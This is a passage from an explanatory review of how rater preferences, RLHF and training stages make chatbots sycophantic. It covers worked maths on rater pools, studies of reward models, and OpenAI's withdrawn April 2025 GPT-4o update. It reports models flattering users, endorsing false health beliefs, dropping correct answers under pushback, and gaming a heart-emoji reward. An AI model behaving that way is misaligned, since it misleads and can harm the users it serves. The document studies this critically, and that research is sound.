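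Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting votes because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. One pair on which nearly all raters make the same choice can outweigh many pairs on which they are nearly evenly split. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth tells the user to double the dose and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the average favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority for agreement that is not unanimous.

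In this example the reversal offers little protection, because it holds only while $\beta$ stays below about 0.1. Beyond that, training has made the double-dose answers too rare to offset the mild endorsements, which raters slightly prefer. Agreement rises from 40% to 47% at $\beta = 1$ and to 82% at $\beta = 5$, whereas a developer who checked only the average gap would expect it to fall.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is also weakest for a pool whose members have different preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that mixing two groups, each of which follows the formula, can produce choices that no single set of scores reproduces. For example, 80% of raters might score a correction 2, a hedged reply 1 and an endorsement 0, while the other 20% score them 0, 1 and 2. The correction then beats the hedge 64% of the time, and the hedge beats the endorsement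 equally often. A single set of scores that fitted both figures would imply that the correction beats the endorsement 76% of the time, but the true figure is 73%.

A misfit of three points is small, but a larger one can reverse the sign of the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average log-odds are +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove a weaker guarantee, that the gap is positive whenever the average log-odds exceed a margin that depends on how badly the scores fit. If all the shares lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted shares are off by two points on average, the margin is 0.22.

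### A mixed pool

The following example uses invented numbers to trace how raters' choices affect the finished model. Assume that the agreeing answers to the flu message are all much alike, as are the correcting answers, so one percentage can describe how each group of raters chooses. Careful raters pick the agreeing answer 20% of the time. Deferential raters, who tend to side with the user, pick it 80% of the time. Inattentive raters click at random, so they pick it half the time.

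In a pool with 60% careful, 25% deferential and 15% inattentive raters, the agreeing answer wins 0.60 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.15 × 50% = 39.5% of comparisons. That gives a reward gap of −0.43. If the shares are 35%, 50% and 15% instead, the agreeing answer wins 54.5% of comparisons and the gap is +0.18. The table shows how training on each pool's preferences changes a base model that initially agrees 40% of the time.

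| Careful / deferential / inattentive | Choices for the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Model agrees at β = 1 | at β = 5 | at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 39.5% | −0.43 | 30% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 35 / 50 / 15 | 54.5% | +0.18 | 44% | 62% | 96% |

At $\beta = 5$, replacing a quarter of the pool increases the model's agreement rate more than eightfold, although the raters' rate rises by only 15 points. The outcome depends just as much on $\beta$, which the developer sets. With light training, the two models' agreement rates differ by 14 points, and with heavy training the models behave in opposite ways.

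Random clicks weaken a rater pool's leaning without reversing it, so the trained model stays closer to the base model's behavior. The base model endorsed the tablets in 40% of its replies. If the 15% of random clickers left the first pool, the remaining raters would pick agreement 37.6% of the time, the gap would be −0.50, and the trained model would agree 5% of the time at $\beta = 5$. If half of all clicks were random, the gap would shrink to −0.25 and the model would agree 16% of the time. If nine in ten were random, the gap would be −0.05 and the model would agree 34% of the time.

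Deferential raters can reverse the sign. In the pools above they have to outnumber the careful raters to do so, because 80% lies as far above half as 20% lies below it. If deferential raters were more one-sided, fewer would be enough. Suppose careful raters pick agreement 30% of the time and deferential ones 95%, with nobody clicking at random. A deferential share of $d$ tips the pool when

$$0.30\,(1-d) + 0.95\,d > 0.50$$

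which holds once $d$ reaches 31%. More than two-thirds of the raters would still be careful, and the training would push the model towards endorsing the tablets. If 15% of the whole pool clicked at random, deferential raters would need to make up only 26% of it, because the random clicks favour neither side.

Taking the majority of several ratings of the same pair can strengthen a pool's leaning. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many developers deliberately keep only the majority verdict on each pair and treat dissenting ratings as noise. This helps in the first pool, which leans towards correction. If three of its raters, drawn at random, vote on the flu pair, the majority picks agreement 34% of the time, compared with 39.5% for a single rater. The second pool already leans towards agreement, and majority voting makes this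 worse by raising the figure from 54.5% to 57%.

The groups needn't consist of different people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the same rater may choose differently under stress, and that the reward model learns the average over the states raters were in. Brief, unrelated shifts would average out over a large dataset, but a lasting shift in one direction would not, even if each rater's state is independent of the others'. Conditions that affect a whole workforce could produce such a shift, and a developer who checks raters only against one another might not notice. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but reports no experiments, and it focuses more on distress than on deference. Its argument still fits the example, because the percentages can describe shares of judgements instead of shares of people.

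The arithmetic also doesn't depend on why a rater picks the answer that agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues consider raters who share the user's mistake and raters who want to be supportive. They conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will train more sycophantic models, because these raters would share the user's mistakes.

### What a single score leaves out

If every rater in the second pool were replaced by someone who picked the agreeing answer 54.5% of the time, the reward model would learn the same gap. The developer therefore could not tell from the score whether the raters were nearly indifferent or sharply divided. Better instructions might settle a nearly indifferent pool, but if the pool is divided, someone has to decide whose judgement to follow.

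*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls information that affects ratings but never reaches the reward model "hidden context". Examples include who the rater was and what instructions they followed. Omitting this information does no damage if it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, independently for each, because the learned scores still rank answers by how good raters find them on average. Deference breaks this condition because it favours one kind of answer.

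Their main illustration is an assistant that advises students on applying to college. A company trains it on ratings from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poor students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out. Suppose reading about the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80% of students and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. An answer that mentions the grant is better by 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons and so scores 1.4 lower. A comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. An answer that warmly endorses using leftover antibiotics could win in the same way, by mildly pleasing many users while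 badly harming a few.

With more than two answers, a single set of scores can also contradict the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the correcting flu answer to the agreeing one. The agreeing answer beats a third answer, which rambles and gives no advice, 80% of the time, and the correcting answer beats it 60% of the time. If raters see all three pairs equally often, the agreeing answer wins 62.5% of its comparisons and the correcting answer 57.5%. The reward model therefore scores the agreeing answer higher, although most raters prefer the correcting one.

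Whether the model learns to correct can therefore depend on which other replies the developer showed, and it also depends on how the developer processes the votes. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the developer first reduced each pair to its majority verdict, the scores would follow the number of contests each answer wins. The correction would then come first because it wins both of its contests. They add that the Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others reject. That might help a bland, hedged reply to the flu message more than either a firm correction or a warm endorsement.

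Raters who understood the Borda rule could exploit it. A rater who wanted the correction to win could vote for the rambling reply over the endorsement, even if she thought the endorsement was better, to lower the endorsement's score. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer this incentive from voting theory and don't report any raters acting on it.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much satisfaction such a procedure can lose. They describe the fitted scores as the preferences of a "mythical" user who best explains everybody's choices. If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee the highest possible average satisfaction. For standard RLHF, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially as people's choices follow their preferences more strictly. These results concern the least favourable population, so they don't show how large the loss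 is for a typical dataset.

Developers can at least detect some hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested these models on Bai and colleagues' data, in which some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data. The figure fell to 53% on the two combined, although nobody had told the model that the data mixed two sets of instructions. A similar drop might reveal a pool split between careful and deferential raters, but the experiment didn't test that, and a wide range of scores wouldn't show which group was right.

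### Tests on existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a false belief, which the theory does not establish. They used factual questions to which earlier researchers had added pressure from the user. In one version, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, then suggests a wrong answer by saying, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In another, the user rejects the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

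For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and public reward models trained on human comparisons scored them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

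On most prompts, the reward models favoured the correction, and training on those prompts should reduce sycophancy. The estimate for the rest is uncertain because the researchers told the model to support the user when producing one set of answers and to put accuracy first when producing the other. They acknowledge that the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging style, and they didn't control for length or tone. Some prompts also contain no clear error, such as one that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

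The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap, drew varying numbers of answers from a different model, and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. As the number of draws rose, the share of sycophantic answers went up on prompts with a positive gap and down on prompts with a negative one. The same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners, which makes this result less surprising. But the test also shows that a gap measured on answers written to order predicts what happens to answers another model writes without such instructions. The test covers only the second step, from scores to behaviour, and doesn't involve the raters' choices.

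Shapira and colleagues also compared that model with a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, and found that the trained version was more sycophantic. This fits the theory, but they took both models ready-made from an open-source project, so the comparison doesn't show that the gaps they measured caused the difference. They also derived a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but did not train a model with it.

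Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, four of them close to the best available at the time. They kept only the questions that a reward model got right when the user suggested nothing, which removed those where it might have preferred the user's answer simply for lack of knowledge. When they added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, the reward models preferred the user's wrong answer in about 24% to 63% of cases.

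Three of the five reward models came from the same developer and went through the same training process, but started from different language models. They favored the user's mistake in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases. Differences this large suggest that the starting model affects how sycophantic a reward model is, even when the preference data stay the same. Replacing the raters may therefore not be enough to fix a given reward model.

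Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding a pattern in a reward model's internal activity that separates agreement from disagreement with the user, and subtracting it. The same technique had reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty. It failed for agreement because the reward models became less likely to favor users' correct suggestions as well as their wrong ones, or got worse in other ways. One of the five reward models preferred the user's suggestion in 99.6% of cases when the suggestion was right and 58% when it was wrong. Such a model has learned a useful pattern, that users are often right, but applies it too widely.

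Neither group of researchers varied the rater pool. They measured what reward models that other people had trained scored highly, which can't show how the scores would have changed with more careful or more knowledgeable raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) comes closer to testing the raters' influence by comparing preference data. In the votes from Chatbot Arena and in Bai and colleagues' data, raters often favoured the more validating answer, while in Meta's Community Alignment data they often disfavoured it. But the three projects also differed in their prompts and instructions, so the difference can't be attributed to the raters alone.

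## How much of sycophancy comes from preference data

A chatbot can become sycophantic before anyone rates its answers. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it to imitate the replies in example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually comes third, so raters are only one possible source of sycophancy.

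### The case against the raters

The usual argument for blaming sycophancy on preference training comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five deferred to users. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. The developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in that feedback.

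They took 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from these features:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters cared about that feature, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so this is a Bradley–Terry model in which the features determine the score difference. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

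With everything else equal, a single feature changed the chance that raters chose a response by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of their choices, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. The formula adds the two effects, so it can't show whether raters like agreement equally when the user is right and when she is wrong.

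A six-point difference can still matter. An answer that wins 56% of comparisons scores 0.24 higher than the alternative. If every answer that agreed with the user had that lead, a model that initially agreed 40% of the time would agree 46% of the time after light training ($\beta = 1$) and 69% after heavier training ($\beta = 5$).

Sharma and colleagues found more mixed results in real training. They used the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. When they sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the answers became less likely to repeat a user's mistake. But two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model more often went along with users who credited a poem to the wrong poet, and its feedback on a text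 depended more on whether the user liked it.

The researchers made a second version of the reward model by adding a user's request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. Choosing answers with this version consistently gave less sycophantic results. In another test, on 266 common misconceptions, the original version preferred a persuasive endorsement of the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. The endorsements had an advantage, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 drafts using another reward model.

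Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the earlier training stages had probably contributed. They added that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy persisted.

### Agreement with users who are right

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, tries to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. A language model grades each answer in two steps. It first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or impossible to verify. It then places the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. If a claim called for correction and the answer doesn't challenge it, the model flags the answer as inappropriate agreement.

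The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, and expert labels on 93% of another 99. Its verdicts are less certain on the preference data themselves, where it flagged 42% of answers, while two other language models given the same instructions flagged 31% and 32%. Raters leaned towards the more agreeable answer in each dataset according to all three models, so the direction is more reliable than the exact figures.

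The researchers applied the grader to Bai and colleagues' data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Meta's own Community Alignment data. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The last two columns cover the pairs in which the grader flagged only one answer.

| Dataset | Chose more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chose less agreeable | Gap (points) | Chose the flagged answer | Chose the unflagged answer |
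|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

The Meta researchers think these results weaken the simple explanation that people reward flattery and models learn it. The gaps are modest, and raters often favoured agreement when it was warranted. The gap on valid factual claims was 14.5 points in Bai and colleagues' data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Raters in all three datasets also tended to avoid answers that challenged a valid claim.

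The gaps are small partly because the grader flagged both answers or neither in most pairs, so raters could not reward or punish unwarranted agreement. In Bai and colleagues' data, only 15% of comparisons had exactly one flagged answer. Raters picked the flagged answer in 58% of those, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Because a reward model learns from the differences within pairs, the 58% is a better guide to the raters' leaning than the gap of about 2 points across all pairs. It corresponds to a score difference of 0.32, though some of that may be because the flagged answers were longer or better written.

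Rewarding warranted agreement can also cause problems. *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that a dataset full of valid claims may favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded. One of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested fits that pattern.

### Three datasets and three pools

The datasets differ most on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. On these claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Bai and colleagues' data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters and Bai and colleagues' workers both judged replies to their own messages, yet the workers' gap was close to Community Alignment's, so people's liking for being flattered themselves probably doesn't explain Arena's gap on its own.

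The datasets also differed in ways other than who rated the answers. About 30% of the Community Alignment conversations contained moral or interpersonal claims, against 18% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in Bai and colleagues' data. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who signalled that they didn't want to be contradicted, and the preference for agreement was generally stronger in such users' conversations. The two answers in each Chatbot Arena comparison also usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways. Bai and colleagues asked raters to choose the more helpful answer, whereas Meta designed Community Alignment to record differences in values, which may have led people to judge more critically.

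Language doesn't seem to explain the contrast, because Community Alignment's gap was just as small, at +0.7 points, in its English conversations. Its American participants favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when the user had made a false factual claim, though in a small sample of 375 comparisons. They favoured the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves. Raters chosen because they dislike flattery might therefore still favour answers that agree with a user's factual mistakes, such as mistakes about antibiotics.

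The stakes of a claim also had no consistent effect. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, while in Bai and colleagues' data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. To compare the pools fairly, researchers would have to give them the same pairs and instructions.

### A rubric that rewards agreement

An AI judge can favour agreement because of how its instructions define a good answer. The Meta researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause this, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and asked Claude to write a scoring rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that prioritised the opposite of that value.

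They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each rubric, with a language model as the judge. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to pursue the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was 2.95 points before rounding, up from 0.34 at step 10, and was still growing. It was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points. Training on a neutral rubric gave 37.9%, so stressing the values added 2 points.

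The researchers chose these values to bring out the effect, and 20 values drawn at random gave differences in both directions. The experiment shows that a kindly worded rubric can teach a model to agree with users, but not how often this happens in practice. Guidelines that ask human raters to favor supportive answers might have the same effect, but the researchers didn't test human raters.

### Following models through training

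The Meta study measured preferences but did not train a model on the human choices. To find out when sycophancy appears, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models whose developers had released a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage of training. The first test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues against it. The second counts how often it sides with the user on politics, philosophy or AI research, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures social sycophancy in advice. The table gives each checkpoint's scores in per cent.

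| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised stage | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
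| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of its sycophancy score after preference training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's largest rise after the supervised stage, 11.7 points on opinions, came from a later stage that rewards answers a program can check.

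Tülu 3's opinion score rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during the preference stage. Measured from the neutral 50%, the model's lean towards the user grew by about a fifth, so the 92% figure slightly understates the importance of that stage. Still, most of the scores moved far more before the preference stage than during it.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded the models' internal activity during agreeing and disagreeing answers, took the average difference as a sycophancy pattern, and measured how strongly training examples activated it. Supervised examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised ones. The researchers concluded that the supervised stage exposes a model to more sycophancy than the preference stage does.

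That argument is weaker evidence than the test scores. In OLMo 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematical word problems, which contain no user belief to endorse, so something besides sycophancy must be activating the pattern. Counting examples also doesn't reflect how preference training works, because a model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. In all three families, the chosen answers activated the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones.

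### Whose preferences these were

Human raters did not choose the preferred answers in these models' preference data. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that GPT-4o rated each answer in Tülu 3's data from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a lower-scoring one as the rejected one.

For many of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B, without anyone judging them (*Olmo 3*, 2025). A GPT model judged most of the remaining pairs. The method of pairing a large model with a small one comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which estimates that GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000. Judging by their names, SmolLM3's two preference sets are Tülu 3's collection and a version of it with answers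 from the same two Qwen models.

Yang and colleagues showed that preference training added little sycophancy when developers used AI-made preferences. They didn't test whether human raters would have added more. They did score one set of human preferences, from Reddit, and found that the more popular of two replies activated the sycophancy pattern more strongly in about 52% of pairs. But Reddit users were voting on replies that other people had written, which is very different from judging a chatbot.

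Human raters may also have shaped the supervised stage indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading chatbots, which their developers had already trained on preferences, wrote a sizeable part of the supervised examples. If raters had taught one of those chatbots to endorse the leftover tablets, a new model could learn the habit by imitating its replies, and the habit would appear in the tests as an effect of supervised fine-tuning. The companies don't publish their training recipes, so the researchers couldn't measure this influence.

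### Changing the preference data

Preference data can have a much larger effect than Yang and colleagues found. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as by demanding that the model admit a mistake. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after the supervised stage and 32% of the time after the preference stage.

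The researchers suspected the two Qwen models, because the large one gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. They returned to the supervised checkpoint and trained it only on pairs of those two models' answers. When the large model's answers were the chosen ones, OLMo 3 gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels to make the tiny model's answers the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. They repeated the training with other pairs of models, and the ratio between the paired models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results.

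Very few examples in the data looked sycophantic. Only 4% had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11, none of which had a sycophantic reply. Removing the most suspicious examples barely reduced sycophancy unless much of the dataset was removed. The sycophancy seems to have come from slight differences across many ordinary answers.

Results from Tülu 3 support this explanation. The official version became slightly less sycophantic during preference training. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on the same prompts with new answers from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. Only the preference pairs had changed, so they must have caused the difference.

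Raters who never reward flattery might therefore still spread it by choosing, for good reasons, the answers of a stronger model that happens to be more sycophantic. A nurse who always picks the clearer explanation, for example, could pass on the model's sycophancy without ever seeing it. However, Blank and colleagues tested only AI-made pairs, and the effect shrank by more than half when a GPT model had chosen among answers from 23 models. Human raters who see answers from many models might pass on even less sycophancy this way, or their own leanings might matter more.

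On the same OLMo 3 checkpoints, Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points in abandoned answers. Their test put more pressure on the model, because many of the rebuttals included invented reasons or citations. The supervised checkpoint already abandoned its answer 60.5% of the time, which left less room for an increase than in a test that starts at 12%. The 3.3-point rise is also an average across subjects, and the rate rose 6.6 points on mathematics but fell 4.5 on medicine.

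### Two ways of giving in

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that such studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. The paper tests 13 checkpoints from five model families on two versions of a multiple-choice task. In one, the prompt includes a claim, such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the model answers first and the user then objects.

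They also separated how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one. The push is how much the claim reduces that lead, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a pretrained model has a lead of 1 and a claim pushes it by 1.5, so it switches. After further training, the lead is 6 and the push is 4, so the model keeps its answer. Counting switches would make the model look less sycophantic after training, even though the claim influences it more.

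Every pretrained model tested was swayed by claims in the prompt, generally more by a professor's than by an unreliable stranger's. Later training made the models much harder to sway but mostly kept this order. Some of the influence had little to do with deference, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

Training had a different effect when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had little confidence in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. The models already did this after supervised fine-tuning.

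Yao and colleagues therefore agree with Yang and colleagues that much of the behaviour appears before preference training, but they disagree about the role of pretraining. In the earlier table, pretrained models abandoned their answers more often than supervised ones. Yao and colleagues found that supervised models did so more often, probably in part because their objection gave no reasons, whereas many of the rebuttals Yang and colleagues used did.

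The two studies' findings on the preference stage are consistent. Yao and colleagues found that this stage made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to an objection and OLMo 2 more likely. *Olmo 3* describes the two models as sharing the same kind of labelling process, so both used AI-judged preferences. The researchers had only pretrained and finished versions of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, so they couldn't isolate the preference stage for those models. None of these studies of training stages measured the effect of preferences supplied by people.

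### Sycophancy the raters didn't cause

Some sycophancy depends on what a model reads while it is in use. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports tests of 14 models on messages designed to tempt them into unwarranted agreement. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Without a profile, rates ranged from 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to almost 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers wrote the messages for invented people, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Still, the wide range suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how sycophantic their models become.

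Better raters could reduce sycophancy even if current raters cause little of it. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on OLMo 3's preference pairs almost eliminated a sycophantic habit the model had learned earlier in training. No developer would want to use this fix, because it teaches the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers, but it shows that preference data can remove sycophancy it didn't create. The studies of training stages measured the effects of existing preference data, and raters who reliably chose corrections would produce different data.

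## What happens when users rate the answers they receive

Users' ratings cost a developer almost nothing to collect, because the woman with the leftover antibiotics can click thumbs up or thumbs down as soon as she has read her reply. In April 2025 OpenAI used such ratings in a new way to train ChatGPT, and it withdrew the updated model within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

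OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the clicks probably added to the resulting sycophancy.

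As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.4 points above endorsements, while the thumbs signal scores endorsements 0.8 points above corrections. If the thumbs signal makes up a tenth of the total reward, corrections stay 0.28 points ahead. At a third, the two are level, and at half, endorsements lead by 0.2. Several changes that each take a little weight from the main signal could together put endorsements ahead, even if none would alone.

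OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the clicks, so nobody outside the company knows how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports a firmer conclusion, that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But it also reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was itself sycophantic, so the signal added in April can't be the whole cause.

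OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, but none of its standard evaluations tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people preferred the update and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. Staff who tried the model by hand had doubts. OpenAI writes that some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' preference and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

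A few people who knew the company's guidelines well had noticed a problem that didn't show up in the average of users' choices. Vocal users complained almost immediately after the update became public. They may have been different people from those who liked it in the test, or people may tire of flattery when it is repeated. We can't tell which from OpenAI's accounts.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, for its next major model, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score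 fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI was still using users' preference rates, among other signals, to train the router that decides which model answers a message.

### Giving users' approval more weight

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta published the kind of comparison that OpenAI did not. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to users' approval, measured by the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the few users who give them have a great deal of influence. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would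 receive a heart.

The researchers then assigned real users at random to the three versions. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. Adding the heart reward with a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the model's tone became more "positive and bubbly". When the researchers optimized too hard for hearts, the model learned to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use a heart to close a conversation.

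The heart reward also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people rarely give hearts to replies that refuse their requests. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Corrections may score low for the same reason, but the experiment doesn't show that the model endorsed more false beliefs, because hearts, helpfulness and safety don't measure sycophancy directly.

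*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in feedback on Anthropic's chatbot. It looked for conversations that could disempower people in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline when this potential was moderate or severe. The paper suggests this may be a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but acknowledges that some people may really want to defer.

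### How people rate advice that takes their side

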